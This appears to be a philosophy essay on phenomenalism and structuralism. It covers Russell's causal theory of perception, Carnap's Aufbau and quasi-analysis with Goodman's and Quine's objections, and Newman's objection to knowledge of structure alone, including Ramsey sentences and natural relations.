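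His main objection was that it is hard to see how something imaginary could be essential to a causal law. Suppose that people see a dictaphone, an early recording machine, before and after a conversation but not during it, and it later plays the conversation back. If there are only percepts, no machine existed while the people were talking, so the law has to connect their words directly with the later sounds. What the machine plays also depends on where it was during the conversation, but on this theory it was nowhere. If a camera and a man behind a curtain provide matching records, the phenomenalist has to accept another agreement without explanation, as with Perrin's measurements of the number of molecules.

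Sound raises a similar problem. When a gun goes off on a hill, someone a kilometre away hears it about three seconds after seeing the flash. The delay depends on the distance, whether or not anyone is standing in between, and Russell found it odd that merely "ideal" space should have this effect. He also could not believe that the furniture disappears each time a person blinks, particularly when another spectator sees no change in it.

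Russell did not think any of these points was conclusive, and a phenomenalist can consistently accept laws that connect percepts across gaps. The dictaphone point is still strong. If the "ideal" percepts were only shorthand, it should be possible to state the laws without them, but he observed that actual percepts alone do not determine which percepts come next.

These arguments are stronger objections to Mill than to Russell's own earlier theory, in which real sensibilia could fill the gaps. But by 1927 Russell no longer assumed that the events in the gaps resemble what a person would perceive there. Light becomes a different physical process when it reaches the eye, so what happens before that is presumably unlike a visual percept. The earlier events cause the percept and are continuous with it, and Russell now inferred that they occur because this made the laws simpler and left fewer gaps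 in them.

Scholars disagree about how large a change this was. Steen, in *Russell on Matter and Our Knowledge of the External World*, notes that Russell did not consider his 1914 view phenomenalist and said he had never given up the causal theory of perception. Hamilton, in a thesis on Russell's neutral monism, finds no radical change after 1918. Elkind and Shipley, in *Why Russell Was Not an Epistemic Structural Realist*, argue that he continued to follow the maxim of construction in his later books. They have a good case, since in 1927 Russell still treats a physical object as a group of events arranged around a centre, as he did the penny in 1914.

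But Russell weakened the inference by abandoning the rule that inferred things should resemble what is given. He acknowledged that the argument for unperceived physical events was not as good as the argument for other people's percepts, because nobody can experience those events. He could say how the events are arranged and that they cause percepts, but not what they are like in themselves. He therefore concluded that people know only the structure of the physical world, a claim Newman would later dispute.

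## Carnap's construction of the world from elementary experiences

After Russell had stopped trying to construct the physical world from experience alone, he concluded that people know only its structure. Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), who moved to Vienna in 1926, thought structure would make such a construction possible. In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* ("The Logical Structure of the World", 1928), usually called the *Aufbau*, he adopted Russell's maxim about constructions and set out to define every concept of science, from colours to religions, in terms of one person's experiences and a single relation between them.

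### A map without names

Carnap used a railway map to explain description by structure, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Aufbau* quotes at length. The map covers Europe and Asia and shows how the lines connect the stations, but it has no names and ignores distances. Someone who inspects the real network can still work out which station each dot represents. She starts with the junctions where the most lines meet. If twenty junctions have eight lines each, she counts the stations along each line from each junction to the next, and is unlikely to find two junctions with the same eight numbers. If she does, she compares their neighbours.

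A very small network works in the same way. Suppose three branch lines leave one junction, with one, two and three stations on them. "The last station on the longest branch" picks out only one station, and every other station has a description of the same sort. If two of the branches had two stations each, nothing on the map would distinguish the ends of those branches. Carnap would then look for a difference in relations other than railway lines. He held that two places that matched in every relation known to science would differ only subjectively, in that a person might be at one and not at the other.

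Carnap wanted purely structural descriptions because people have different experiences and cannot compare how red looks to each of them, though they can agree on structure, such as that orange comes between red and yellow. He concluded that science can be the same for everyone only if all its statements are about structure.

### Definitions and their starting point

A definition in Carnap's system has to let people replace any sentence that contains the defined term with one that doesn't. Carnap did not require the two sentences to have the same sense, only that the old and new terms apply to the same things. Leitgeb (2008), in *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?*, points out that agreement in truth value alone would be too easy to achieve, since someone who knew all the truths could translate every one of them as "everything is identical with itself" and every falsehood as the denial of that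 sentence. In the preface to the second edition of the *Aufbau*, Carnap said that the agreement must hold by logic or by laws of nature, which is close to requiring the same truth conditions.

Carnap arranged his definitions in the order in which we find things out. We learn about a society's religion from what its members think, write and build, about other people's feelings from their voices and faces, and about voices and faces from our own experience. He therefore began with one person's experience, though he thought a system with a physical basis would serve the empirical sciences better.

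Mach's elements were separate colours, sounds and pressures. Carnap started instead with *elementary experiences*. An elementary experience is everything a person sees, hears and feels at one moment, and within the system it has no parts. Carnap chose this starting point because he was impressed by the Gestalt psychologists, who had found that people experience wholes before they pick out parts.

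The one basic relation is remembered similarity. It holds between two elementary experiences if the person remembers the earlier one as similar to the later one in some respect. For example, the earlier experience may include a light red spot at the upper left of what she sees, and the later one a dark red spot a little lower down. (That is how Carnap explains the relation to his readers. The system itself cannot mention spots until it has defined them.)

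### Quasi-analysis

Carnap has to recover colours and sounds from items that have no parts. Gottlob Frege and Russell had already shown how to do this kind of thing when the relation is exact sameness in some respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives the example of "is the same model as", which sorts all cars into classes that do not overlap, so a philosopher can take a model to be the class of all cars of that model. Classes of similar things, however, have to overlap, because red resembles purple and purple resembles blue, but red does not resemble blue.

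Carnap's method for such cases is *quasi-analysis*. He first ignores which experience came earlier, and calls two experiences *part-similar* if the person remembers either one as similar to the other. (Each experience also counts as part-similar to itself.) He then defines a *similarity circle* as a class *C* of experiences that meets two conditions:

1. Every two members of *C* are part-similar.
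2. No experience outside *C* is part-similar to every member of *C*.

For example, suppose a person has only four experiences, and two experiences are part-similar only when they share a colour.

| Experience | Colours in it | Part-similar to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 2 |
| 2 | Red, blue | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | Blue, green | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | Green | 3 |

Carnap may use only the last column. It gives him the circles {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, since the two members of each are part-similar and no third experience is part-similar to both. These circles contain exactly the experiences with red, blue and green, respectively. He can now define "experience 2 has two qualities" to mean that it belongs to two circles, without dividing experience 2 into parts. He cannot yet say which circle corresponds to red, because he knows the qualities only by their places in the pattern, like the stations on the map.

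The procedure needs only a list of pairs, so a machine could carry it out. Carnap restated his definitions as instructions for operating on such lists, and Leitgeb quotes Clark Glymour's remark that in doing so Carnap "wrote the first artificial intelligence program".

Real experiences can be part-similar when their colours are merely close, so a similarity circle corresponds to a small range of shades and positions. To isolate a single shade at a single place, Carnap looks for experiences that several circles have in common, and he calls the resulting classes *quality classes*. But two circles may share members by accident, for instance if somebody once smelled coffee while looking at something red. Carnap therefore disregards overlaps that are small relative to the classes involved. This helps with cases like the coffee example, but Goodman and others showed that it does not exclude every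 accidental overlap.

### Companionship and imperfect community

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, found a more serious problem at the earlier step. In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), he described two ways similarity circles can fail to match the qualities. Pincock shows in *Carnap's Logical Structure of the World* that either failure can occur with only three experiences.

| Case | Experience 1 | Experience 2 | Experience 3 | Classes Carnap wants | Circles he gets |
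|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difficulty | Red | Red | Red | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Companionship | Red, blue | Red, blue | Red | {1, 2, 3} for red, {1, 2} for blue | {1, 2, 3} |
| Imperfect community | Blue, green | Green, red | Red, blue | {1, 3} for blue, {1, 2} for green, {2, 3} for red | {1, 2, 3} |

In the companionship case, blue never occurs without red. Experience 3 is part-similar to both members of the class {1, 2}, so that class cannot be a circle and blue never gets a class of its own. In the imperfect community case, every two experiences share a colour, but no colour occurs in all three. The method produces one quality that does not exist and misses the three that do. In larger examples, it may find all the real qualities and add a false one.

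Carnap has the same information in all three cases in the table, which is that each experience is part-similar to the other two. No rule that works from this information could give the right answer every time, so the fault does not lie in his definition of a circle. Leitgeb notes that replacing similarity between two experiences with similarity among three, or any other fixed number, would not help.

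Carnap had seen some of these problems and replied that they would not arise for a person with enough experiences of enough different kinds, and that where quasi-analysis failed, actual thinking would go wrong too. This is a reasonable reply to the companionship problem, since someone who had never seen blue without red might well not have learned to tell them apart. But it is a poor reply to the problem of imperfect community, because a person who saw blue with green, then green with red, then red with blue would hardly conclude that all three scenes had a colour in common.

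Variety of experience does not remove the problem either. Leitgeb found that a person with realistic experiences is very likely to end up with false qualities. Two elementary experiences are part-similar if they share even one similar spot, and each includes so much that three of them can easily resemble one another in pairs, each pair for a different reason. Friedman (1987), in *Carnap's Aufbau Reconsidered*, takes Goodman's difficulties less seriously, since Carnap admitted that his definitions relied on empirical assumptions and was willing to revise them. But if the information is missing from the basic relation, revising the definitions cannot supply it. Carnap would have to change the basis, and in the second edition he said he would now start with qualities, as Goodman had.

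### Picking out sight by its dimensions

If the quality classes were constructed correctly, Carnap could sort them into senses. He calls two quality classes similar if every experience in one is part-similar to every experience in the other. A chain of similar classes leads from any colour to any other, through the shades and positions in between, but no such chain leads from a colour to a musical note. Each sense consists of all the quality classes that such chains connect to one another.

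Carnap still needs to say which sense is sight, and he must do it by structure. He observes that a spot of colour can vary in five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, hue, saturation and brightness. He thinks no other sense has five dimensions, so he defines sight as the sense that does. He then separates the two dimensions of place from the three of colour by similar means. He defines particular colours much later, once he has physical objects to refer to, so that green, for instance, is the colour of foliage.

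This definition of sight has a mathematical flaw. Carnap used a notion of dimension that depends on what is needed to cut a point off from its surroundings: a surface in a solid, a line on a surface, and a pair of points on a line. If a space has only finitely many points, each is already cut off and the dimension is zero. Carnap assumed that a person has only finitely many experiences, and these yield only finitely many quality classes. Every sense therefore has dimension zero, and the definition fails to distinguish sight from the other senses. Goodman also noticed this, and Friedman, who treats the other difficulties as minor, agrees that this one ruins the construction as it stands.

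### The laziest world

Carnap gives his definitions up to this point in full. For physical objects he has only an outline. He begins with quadruples of real numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*, *t*), which serve as points of space and time, and assigns colours to them. He lists twelve aims for the assignment, which include the following:

- The observer's viewpoint should follow a continuous path.
- Each colour she sees should lie somewhere along a straight line of sight from that viewpoint.
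- Colours should travel along continuous paths, which should curve as little as possible.
- Colours should change, and move, as slowly as possible.

The assignment may also give colours to points that the observer does not see. Suppose that she sees a brown patch, leaves the room and sees it again when she returns. The assignment that changes least keeps brown in the same place while she is away. Carnap can therefore say that a table remains in the empty room without appealing to Berkeley's God or Russell's unsensed appearances. Stable groups of coloured points are visual things. One of them is the observer's body, which is close to her viewpoint and connected with her sensations of touch. After adding the other senses, Carnap replaces colours with the numerical quantities of physics. He then constructs other people's experiences from the movements and words of other bodies, and constructs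 a shared world from what those experiences have in common with the observer's.

W. V. Quine, who admired the book, objected to the assignment of colours in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He described its aim as the "laziest world compatible with our experience", and thought this a good picture of how scientists actually proceed. But Carnap had promised definitions. A definition of "quality *q* is at point *x*, *y*, *z*, *t*" would be a sentence about experience that could take its place. The aims do not provide one. They apply to assignments as wholes, and a later experience may make a different assignment the best one and so alter what is at a point that the observer saw long before. The aims tell people when to accept a statement that *q* is at a point, but not how to do without the words "is at". Quine concluded that Carnap's reduction had failed in principle and not just through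 lack of detail. (In the same paper he extended the point to statements about the physical world in general.)

"In principle" seems too strong, because Carnap had the means to write a definition. Let *A*(*f*) say that the assignment *f* satisfies the aims at least as well as any other assignment does. Carnap could then have written

col = the function *f* such that *A*(*f*),

and defined "brown is at *p*" as col(*p*) = brown. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he uses a definition of this form elsewhere in the *Aufbau*, and David Lewis later recommended the form for theoretical terms in general. The right-hand side mentions only experience, logic and mathematics. It does take in all of the person's experience at once, but nothing in Carnap's rules forbids that.

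The definition works only if exactly one assignment is best, which is doubtful. Suppose a traffic light is red when the observer looks away and green when she looks back. If assignments are ranked by how few changes of colour they contain, as Leitgeb ranks them, an assignment on which the light changed at noon is as good as one on which it changed a minute later. No single assignment is then best, so "col" is undefined.

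Even a unique best assignment could be wrong. Suppose that movers take the brown table out of the unoccupied study at ten, bring it back at eleven, leave no trace and never mention it. The laziest assignment puts brown in the study at half past ten, when there was none. A phenomenalist can answer that nothing is true beyond what the laziest assignment says, but then movers could make it true that the table never left by being careful enough. This case is a better reason than Quine's for thinking that no definition of Carnap's kind has the same truth conditions as a statement about a table.

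### What the book was for

Goodman and Quine read the *Aufbau* as an attempt to complete Russell's programme and reduce knowledge of the world to immediate experience. Friedman argued in 1987 that the book's main purpose was instead to explain how knowledge can be objective even though each person starts from private experiences. On Friedman's reading, Carnap owed less to Hume and Mach than to the followers of Kant who taught in German universities when he was young.

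There is good evidence for Friedman's reading in the text. Carnap spends most of his ingenuity on deriving sensations from something else and only sketches the construction of tables, which makes sense if he wanted to show that even private experience has a structure that science can describe. If he had mainly wanted to reduce tables to sensations, he could have started with sensations and worked hard on the tables. He also says repeatedly that a physical basis would be just as legitimate. Chalmers, in *Carnap's Second Aufbau and David Lewis's Aufbau*, quotes a note of December 1927 in which Carnap told Moritz Schlick, the leader of the Vienna Circle, that he planned another book with a physical basis. He wondered whether to save the title for that book and call the present one "The Logical Structure of Knowledge".

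On this reading, the worst problem is that Carnap describes everything by its structure except remembered similarity, on which all the descriptions depend. He tried to describe this relation by its structure too, but had to stipulate that it was "founded", meaning that people can experience it, and to count "founded" as a term of logic.

Alan Richardson, who also stresses Carnap's debt to Kant's followers, found two ideas of objectivity in the book. Pincock reports that one rests on the structure of remembered similarity and the other on the mathematical structures of physics. Richardson argued that Carnap has no place for the distinction between subjective and objective. Empirical sciences deal only with what is objective, so the distinction cannot belong to any of them, and if it belongs to logic, the line between logic and empirical science disappears. Pincock replies that Carnap was reconstructing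 how people actually come to know things, and needed to find objectivity within that process rather than impose it from outside.

Some evidence also supports the older reading. Carnap says in the *Aufbau* that every scientific statement is at bottom about relations between elementary experiences, and that "empiricism" is a fair name for this view. In his 1963 autobiography he recalled having believed that philosophers should reduce all knowledge to a basis in certainty, and he seems to have accepted Goodman's and Quine's objections. Friedman answers that the *Aufbau* itself shows no such interest in certainty, and he appears to be right about that.

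The two readings are largely compatible, since Carnap may have attempted a phenomenalist reduction for the sake of objectivity. Friedman agrees that Carnap attempted one and that it failed. The readings differ on how much that failure would have mattered to Carnap. We don't need to settle this to judge whether phenomenalism is true, because the system needs its definitions on either reading, and Goodman and Quine object to those definitions.

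### Leitgeb's repair

Leitgeb changes both the basis and the aim of Carnap's construction. His basic items are instances of qualities rather than whole experiences. An example is the range of red that was at the upper left of a person's visual field during the last few moments. He uses two basic relations besides set membership. One item may come wholly before another, and any number of items may overlap in quality, meaning that some exact quality lies within all their ranges. Overlap among three items is a separate fact from overlap between each pair of them, so the basis includes the information that Carnap lacked.

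This also repairs the definition of dimension, with the help of a theorem by Eduard Helly. If every two of several intervals on a line overlap, then some point lies in all of them. This fails for discs in a plane, since three coins can lie in a ring so that each overlaps the other two but none covers the gap in the middle. But if every *three* of several discs in a plane have a point in common, then all of them do. In general, for suitable regions of an *n*-dimensional space, checking every *n* + 1 of them is enough, but checking every *n* is not always enough. Sight is therefore the sense for which checking six items at a time is enough but checking five is not. The test works with finitely many items. Leitgeb measures dimension using the same pattern that lies behind imperfect community, in which items overlap in pairs but have no overlap common to all.

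The repair requires that a person's experience be varied enough for the telling patterns to occur, and that the ranges have no holes or dents. Neither requirement is unreasonable, but Leitgeb has given up Carnap's idea that experience comes in undivided wholes, and starts with something close to what quasi-analysis was supposed to produce.

For physical space he adapts a method due to Frank Ramsey. Let *B*(col) be any statement about which colours are where. Leitgeb translates it as

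there is an *f* such that *A*(*f*) and *B*(*f*),

or in words, "some best assignment makes the statement true". This does not require that there be only one best assignment. It also has the same consequences for experience as the original statement together with the theory of how colours are assigned.

But the translation does not have the same truth conditions as the original statement. In the traffic light example, "The light changed only at noon" and "the light changed only at one minute past noon" cannot both be true, but their translations are both true because each statement holds on some best assignment. Leitgeb accepts this and requires a translation to preserve only *empirical content*, the difference that the truth of a statement would make to possible experience. The two statements about the light have the same empirical content because neither would make any difference to possible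 experience.

Leitgeb can also deal with an objection that Friedman later raised to Carnap's construction. Other people's reports sometimes show that the observer assigned the wrong colours, but Carnap constructs other people out of the colours she has already assigned. Friedman feared that this would lead to an endless series of revisions. Leitgeb keeps the original assignment and uses it, together with the reports, to define a new, corrected one.

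Leitgeb therefore regards Goodman's problems as solved and Quine's as avoided by making a weaker claim. He says that his translations do not reduce physical objects to experience or give the whole meaning of statements about them. So he has given up phenomenalism both as a claim about what exists and as a claim about meaning. He still holds that experience and mathematics are enough to express what a statement about the world implies for experience, which a realist can accept. Statements about probabilities and about dispositions, such as solubility, remain to be treated.

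### Chalmers's repair

David Chalmers instead gives up definition. In *Constructing the World* (2012), he claims that all truths about the world follow from a limited class of basic truths by ideal reasoning. He thinks an ideal reasoner could work out the truth about tables or religions without definitions, much as anyone who knew all the dots in Lewis's picture could tell whether it was cluttered. As Polger explains in a review, Chalmers argues that the objections to Carnap's definitions do not automatically apply to this weaker relation.

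They do not, but Chalmers can say this about tables partly because his basic truths include physical truths as well as truths about experience. He therefore does not have to get from colours in the visual field to colours in a room, the step where Carnap's definitions failed. He also doubts that Carnap needed to take that step. He argues that the book with a physical basis, which Carnap never wrote, could have succeeded and would have become a founding work of physicalism. Carnap had suggested, for example, starting from points of space and time and the strengths of the electromagnetic and gravitational fields at each.

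Chalmers keeps Carnap's ambition to derive everything from a small basis, but his version is harder to test. One counterexample refutes a definition of the kind Carnap proposed. If somebody fails to derive a truth from the basic truths, Chalmers can always reply that an ideal reasoner would have succeeded.

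## Newman's objection to knowledge of structure alone

Russell concluded in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people know only the structure of the unperceived events that cause their percepts. About the physical world, he recommended "complete agnosticism as regards all but its mathematical properties".

Russell assumed that different percepts have different causes. If a woman hears four notes of rising pitch, four different stimuli have reached her ear, and Russell thought it reasonable to suppose that they are ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch. She doesn't know what that property is, but she knows that the stimuli are ordered by it.

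The mathematician Max Newman showed that knowledge of structure alone is hardly knowledge at all. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), he compares the knowledge Russell allows us to what a blind man could learn about a picture from other people's descriptions, and then argues that we would know even less.

### Sameness of structure

Let *A* be a set of things with a relation *R* between some of them, and *B* a set of things with a relation *S*. The two systems have the same structure if there is a one-to-one correspondence *f* between the members of *A* and those of *B* such that, for all *x* and *y* in *A*,

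*R*(*x*, *y*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)).

In Newman's example, *A* is a group of people and *R* is acquaintance. A dot represents each person, and a line joins two dots whenever the two people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are not like people and lines are not like acquaintance. The definition also covers relations among three or more things, but it does not assign a structure to a set of dots with no relation specified.

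Newman thought this notion very useful, and used it to explain what it means to say that matter consists of atoms. The best way to map the passages, halls and tunnels of the London Underground is to draw a plan of each station and then a map on which every station is a dot. Matter is atomic if it falls into groups in the same way. Newman thought that whether matter is atomic was a real question, and that the evidence had shown that it is. He argued that on Russell's account there would have been almost nothing for the evidence to settle.

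### The argument

1. All that anyone knows about the unperceived world is that some relation among its events has a certain structure *W*.
2. Given any collection of things, and any structure *W* that a collection of that size can have, some relation among those things has the structure *W*.
3. So everything that anyone knows about the unperceived world follows from the number of events in it.
4. So nobody knows anything about the unperceived world except, at most, how many events it contains.

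The second premise is a theorem. Take any four things, such as a teapot, the moon, a sneeze and the Eiffel Tower, and let *W* be the structure of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 under "less than". Match the things with the numbers in the order in which I have just listed them. "Less than" holds for six pairs of numbers, so let *R* hold for the six matching pairs of things and no others:

(teapot, moon), (teapot, sneeze), (teapot, tower), (moon, sneeze), (moon, tower), (sneeze, tower).

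*R* is a linear order. For any two of the four things, *R* holds between them in exactly one direction, and whenever *R* holds from *x* to *y* and from *y* to *z*, it holds from *x* to *z*. There are 24 such orders, one for each way of matching the things with the numbers. Other relations arrange the same four things in a ring, or put one of them at the centre of the rest. Votsis (2003) gives the general proof in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, copying a relation from one set to another in this way. If the second set has more members than the first, the copied relation does not involve the extra ones.

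The woman who hears four notes therefore learns only how many stimuli there are from the fact that they form a series in some respect. Adding that their order matches that of the notes doesn't help, because the relation "causes a lower note than" puts them in that order whatever they are like.

Demopoulos and Friedman point out in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that this brings Russell close to the phenomenalism he had rejected. Phenomenalism requires statements about experience to entail statements about physical objects. If statements about physical objects are true as a matter of logic once the number of events is given, then every statement entails them, including statements about experience.

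### Real relations and important ones

The relation *R* above is artificial, since I defined it by listing its pairs. Newman calls such a relation *fictitious*, because its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. Russell might reply that the structure of the world belongs to a *real* relation, and that a real relation with a given structure does not always exist.

Newman answers that real relations are too easy to find. Suppose that we know one structure of the unperceived events and have drawn a map of it. We can then name each event after its dot. If the names of four events are *a*, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links *a* with each of the others and links no other pair. This relation isn't fictitious, because it holds for a reason, but it is obviously not what a physicist is looking for. (The method requires a map on which no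 two dots have matching positions. Otherwise, as with two equal branches on Carnap's railway map, we couldn't tell which event had which name.)

So Russell would have to say that the relation is *important* as well as real. He had used this word to explain how geometry applies to the world. Mathematicians can interpret points as triples of numbers, but the important interpretation is the one that makes geometry part of physics. Russell could pick out that interpretation because only it connects geometry with percepts. That connection can help us choose between collections of things, but not between relations among the same unperceived events when all we know about each relation is which events it links. Importance would therefore have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman thought absurd. Even if some relations had this feature, Russell's claim would still be trivial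 if those relations together generated every possible structure, so he would need evidence that they don't.

Newman concluded that Russell must allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as *causal proximity*, which holds when two events happen near each other or overlap. The structure of the unperceived events under that relation would then be a substantial fact about them.

### Russell's letter

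Russell accepted Newman's conclusion in a letter of 24 April 1928, writing that his own statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial" and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed. He added that he had not really meant them, and had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events could overlap in space and time and that overlap was a relation people could perceive. Demopoulos and Friedman know of no later work in which he discussed the problem.

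In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, Landini (2018) doubts that Russell conceded so much. His evidence is a remark in the letter that a claim about the number of events is not quite so trivial if the number is finite. Landini thinks Russell meant "not finite", though the typed letter shows no sign of a missing word. An order is a *well-ordering* if every non-empty part of it has a first member. Any two well-orderings of four things have the same structure, but well-orderings of an infinite collection can differ in structure. For example, the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on have no last member in their usual order, but they do if we move 0 to the end. Landini argues that Russell's construction of points required a well-ordering of infinitely many events, so their number would not determine their structure.

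This may explain the remark, but it does not answer Newman. An infinite collection of events can be ordered in both of these ways, so the claim that *some* relation orders it in one of them still follows from the number of events.

### Ramsey sentences

Newman's conclusion is slightly unfair to Russell, who also claimed to know how percepts are related. The modern version of the objection allows for this by using a device of Frank Ramsey's, which Leitgeb also adapted in his repair of Carnap. Suppose that a theory Θ contains observational terms *O*<sub>1</sub>, …, *O*<sub>n</sub> and theoretical terms *T*<sub>1</sub>, …, *T*<sub>m</sub>. Its Ramsey sentence keeps the observational terms but replaces each theoretical term with a variable:

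there are *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>m</sub> such that Θ(*O*<sub>1</sub>, …, *O*<sub>n</sub>; *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>m</sub>).

Demopoulos and Friedman take this to be the form in which the Russell of 1927 would state what science knows.

A small theory might consist of two claims: everything that glows contains radium, and everything that contains radium makes a counter click. Its Ramsey sentence is "there is a property *X* such that everything that glows has *X*, and everything that has *X* makes a counter click". This sentence is true if every glowing thing makes a counter click, because *X* can be the property of glowing, and false if some glowing thing does not. The Ramsey sentence is therefore equivalent to the claim that everything that glows makes a counter click.

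Most theories also describe things that nobody can observe. A *model* of such a theory is a collection of things, with properties and relations, in which the theory is true. It is empirically correct if it matches everything observable. Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, states the general result that the Ramsey sentence of Θ is true if and only if Θ has an empirically correct model with as many unobservable things as there really are.

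Newman's copying procedure proves one direction. Given such a model, we can match its unobservable things with the real ones and copy the model's relations across. The copied relations make the Ramsey sentence true. In the other direction, if the Ramsey sentence is true, the real world, with the relations that make the sentence true, is such a model.

Ketland points out that a theory's Ramsey sentence requires the theory to be right about everything observable as well as about how many things there are. Many philosophers have reported the result as if only the number mattered. He objects that someone who believes only the Ramsey sentence hardly differs from a constructive empiricist, who accepts a theory by believing just that it has an empirically correct model, because the only difference is a belief about the number of unobservable things. Ketland allows that the exact result depends on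 how one separates the observable from the unobservable, but thinks that any reasonable way of separating them gives much the same result.

If we count only percepts as observable, Russell's view becomes phenomenalism plus a claim about how many unperceived events there are. If two theories agree about every percept and both allow for the right number of unperceived events, their Ramsey sentences have the same truth value, however much the theories disagree about those events.

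### Relations that people perceive

In *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, Pashby (2015) argues that Russell did not need to change his theory, because he already held that people perceive some relations. On this view, Newman had found an ambiguity in how Russell stated the theory, which would explain why Russell never revised it in print.

If "earlier than" means the same for stimuli as for notes, the claim that the four stimuli occurred in a certain order might be false, even though there are four of them. We can also keep "earlier than" and "overlaps" in a Ramsey sentence instead of replacing them with variables. The sentence is then true only if the theory is right about how unperceived events are arranged in space and time. Variables still replace terms such as "electric charge", but much of physics concerns when and where things happen.

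This answers the charge of triviality, but Newman had already noted a problem with it. People learn what proximity is from pairs of percepts, and Russell would have to extend the concept to events inside an atom. A phenomenalist who talks about other people's percepts needs no such extension, because percepts are things of a familiar kind. And if people can know one relation among unperceived events directly, an idealist may ask why they can't know other things about those events directly too. Demopoulos and Friedman add that Russell gave no account of acquaintance that explains why it should extend to unperceived events. The extension seems reasonable for time, since it is hard to see what it would mean for unperceived events to cause percepts without coming before them. But, like Russell's letter, it gives up the doctrine that people know only structure.

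### Can a claim about structure be informative?

Votsis tries to defend the doctrine. We know from arithmetic that 133 + 123 = 256, but someone who counts a heap of 133 objects and another of 123 also learns something about the world. Likewise, he says, set theory provides every structure that a given number of things can have, but we use experience to pick out one of them. On his account, scientists find the structure of relations between observable things and infer that the corresponding relations between unobservable things share it.

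*Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (Bueno and Meier 2019) quotes Peter Ainsworth's objection that "eggs is eggs" would not become an important truth if somebody discovered it by experiment. Bueno and Meier reply that he overlooks the difference between structures that depend on how the world is and those that do not. But Newman's point is that, once the number of things is fixed, the claim in question does not depend on anything else about the world. We cannot learn from arithmetic alone that there are 256 objects in the two heaps, but we can learn from the number of stimuli alone that some relation puts them in a series. If scientists mean that one *particular* relation has the structure, as Votsis sometimes suggests, their claim is informative, but they need some way of saying which relation they mean.

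Votsis answers that nobody can do this for any relation. He cites Quine's view that we can interpret one theory only by means of another, which needs interpreting in turn. That may be so, but it would be a problem for every account of reference, and it would not add content to Russell's claim.

Lutz (2017) argues in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* that whether the objection succeeds depends on how we read Russell. If we know only that some relations or other fit a theory whose non-logical terms have all been replaced by variables, then all we know is how many things there are. But Russell may have meant that we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between things, without knowing which things they are, and this knowledge would be far from trivial.

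Carnap's unlabelled railway map shows the difference between knowing the structure of a specified relation and knowing only that some relation has that structure. Someone who knows that the map shows the railways of Europe and Asia knows a lot about those railways, because "railway" already picks out a relation for her. If she knew only that the map was correct for some relation between the stations, she would know only how many stations there are. On Lutz's more generous reading, "the relations that actually hold" must also pick out particular relations. But every list of pairs is a relation that actually holds between some things, so we still need a way to exclude most of them.

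### Founded and natural relations

Carnap met the same problem in the *Aufbau* in 1928. He wanted to define remembered similarity as the only relation with a certain structure, but saw that shuffling the elementary experiences and adjusting the pairs to match would produce other relations with the same structure. (Relabeling the hidden states of a learned model can similarly leave its predictions unchanged.) He therefore had to add that the relation was *founded*, meaning a "natural" relation that people can experience. He could not define "founded", but thought it might count as a logical term because it applied to every subject matter.

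Demopoulos and Friedman say that Carnap did what Newman had called absurd, and that no formula containing "founded" is purely logical. Bueno and Meier agree that being general doesn't make a concept logical, since "object" is also general and arguably not logical. They treat foundedness as a matter of experience, and admit that this abandons pure structuralism. They let "experience" cover either unaided observation alone or detection with instruments as well, depending on the reader's philosophy. The narrow reading gives Russell nothing beyond what constructive empiricists already accept. The wide reading gives him more, but people usually know a relation they detect with an instrument only as whatever makes the instrument respond, which is informative only if they already understand what it is for one thing to *make* another respond.

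David Lewis answered more directly that some properties are *natural*. They make things objectively alike and give them their causal powers, whereas most properties are miscellaneous. Green, for instance, is more natural than Goodman's "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Lewis developed this answer partly in reply to Hilary Putnam, who had used an argument much like Newman's to show that a theory that fits all observations can hardly fail to be true, because we can always assign suitable sets of things to its terms. MacBride (2021), in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, treats Carnap's founded relations as a forerunner of Lewis's natural properties and quotes a letter in which Lewis recommends Carnap's passage.

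A Ramsey sentence can then begin "there are *natural* properties and relations such that". The list of pairs that ordered the teapot and the moon no longer counts, and neither does having a name from a different alphabet. People could know that such a sentence is true without knowing which natural relations make it true, so the restriction keeps most of what Russell wanted.

Newman would still ask for evidence that natural relations do not generate every structure. He has a point about linear orders of four things, because mass, temperature and distance from Paris will each usually supply one. But the number of possible structures grows quickly with the number of things. Ten things form 100 ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, and a relation may hold or fail to hold for each pair, so there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible relations. Ten things can be rearranged in 10! ways,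 so at most 10! of these relations share any one structure, and there are more than 10²³ different structures. A thousand natural relations could supply at most a thousand of these. So if natural relations are few, the claim that a natural relation has a specified complicated structure is far from trivial.

Goodman would have rejected that condition. According to MacBride, Goodman thought that calling a property natural can only mean that people are used to classifying things by it, or have devised it for some purpose. Lewis replied that common sense distinguishes green from grue, and that Goodman had to show otherwise. This reply does not prove that the distinction exists in nature, but Newman gave little argument that a distinction of this kind in nature would be absurd.

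To avoid restricting the relations, Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi proposed adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the Ramsey sentence. An arbitrary list of pairs may fit what has happened so far without fitting what the laws of nature require. But Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that their proposal in effect needs the restriction. Demopoulos and Friedman make the related point that we can't pick out the right relations as the ones that occur in laws if those are the relations we are trying to identify.

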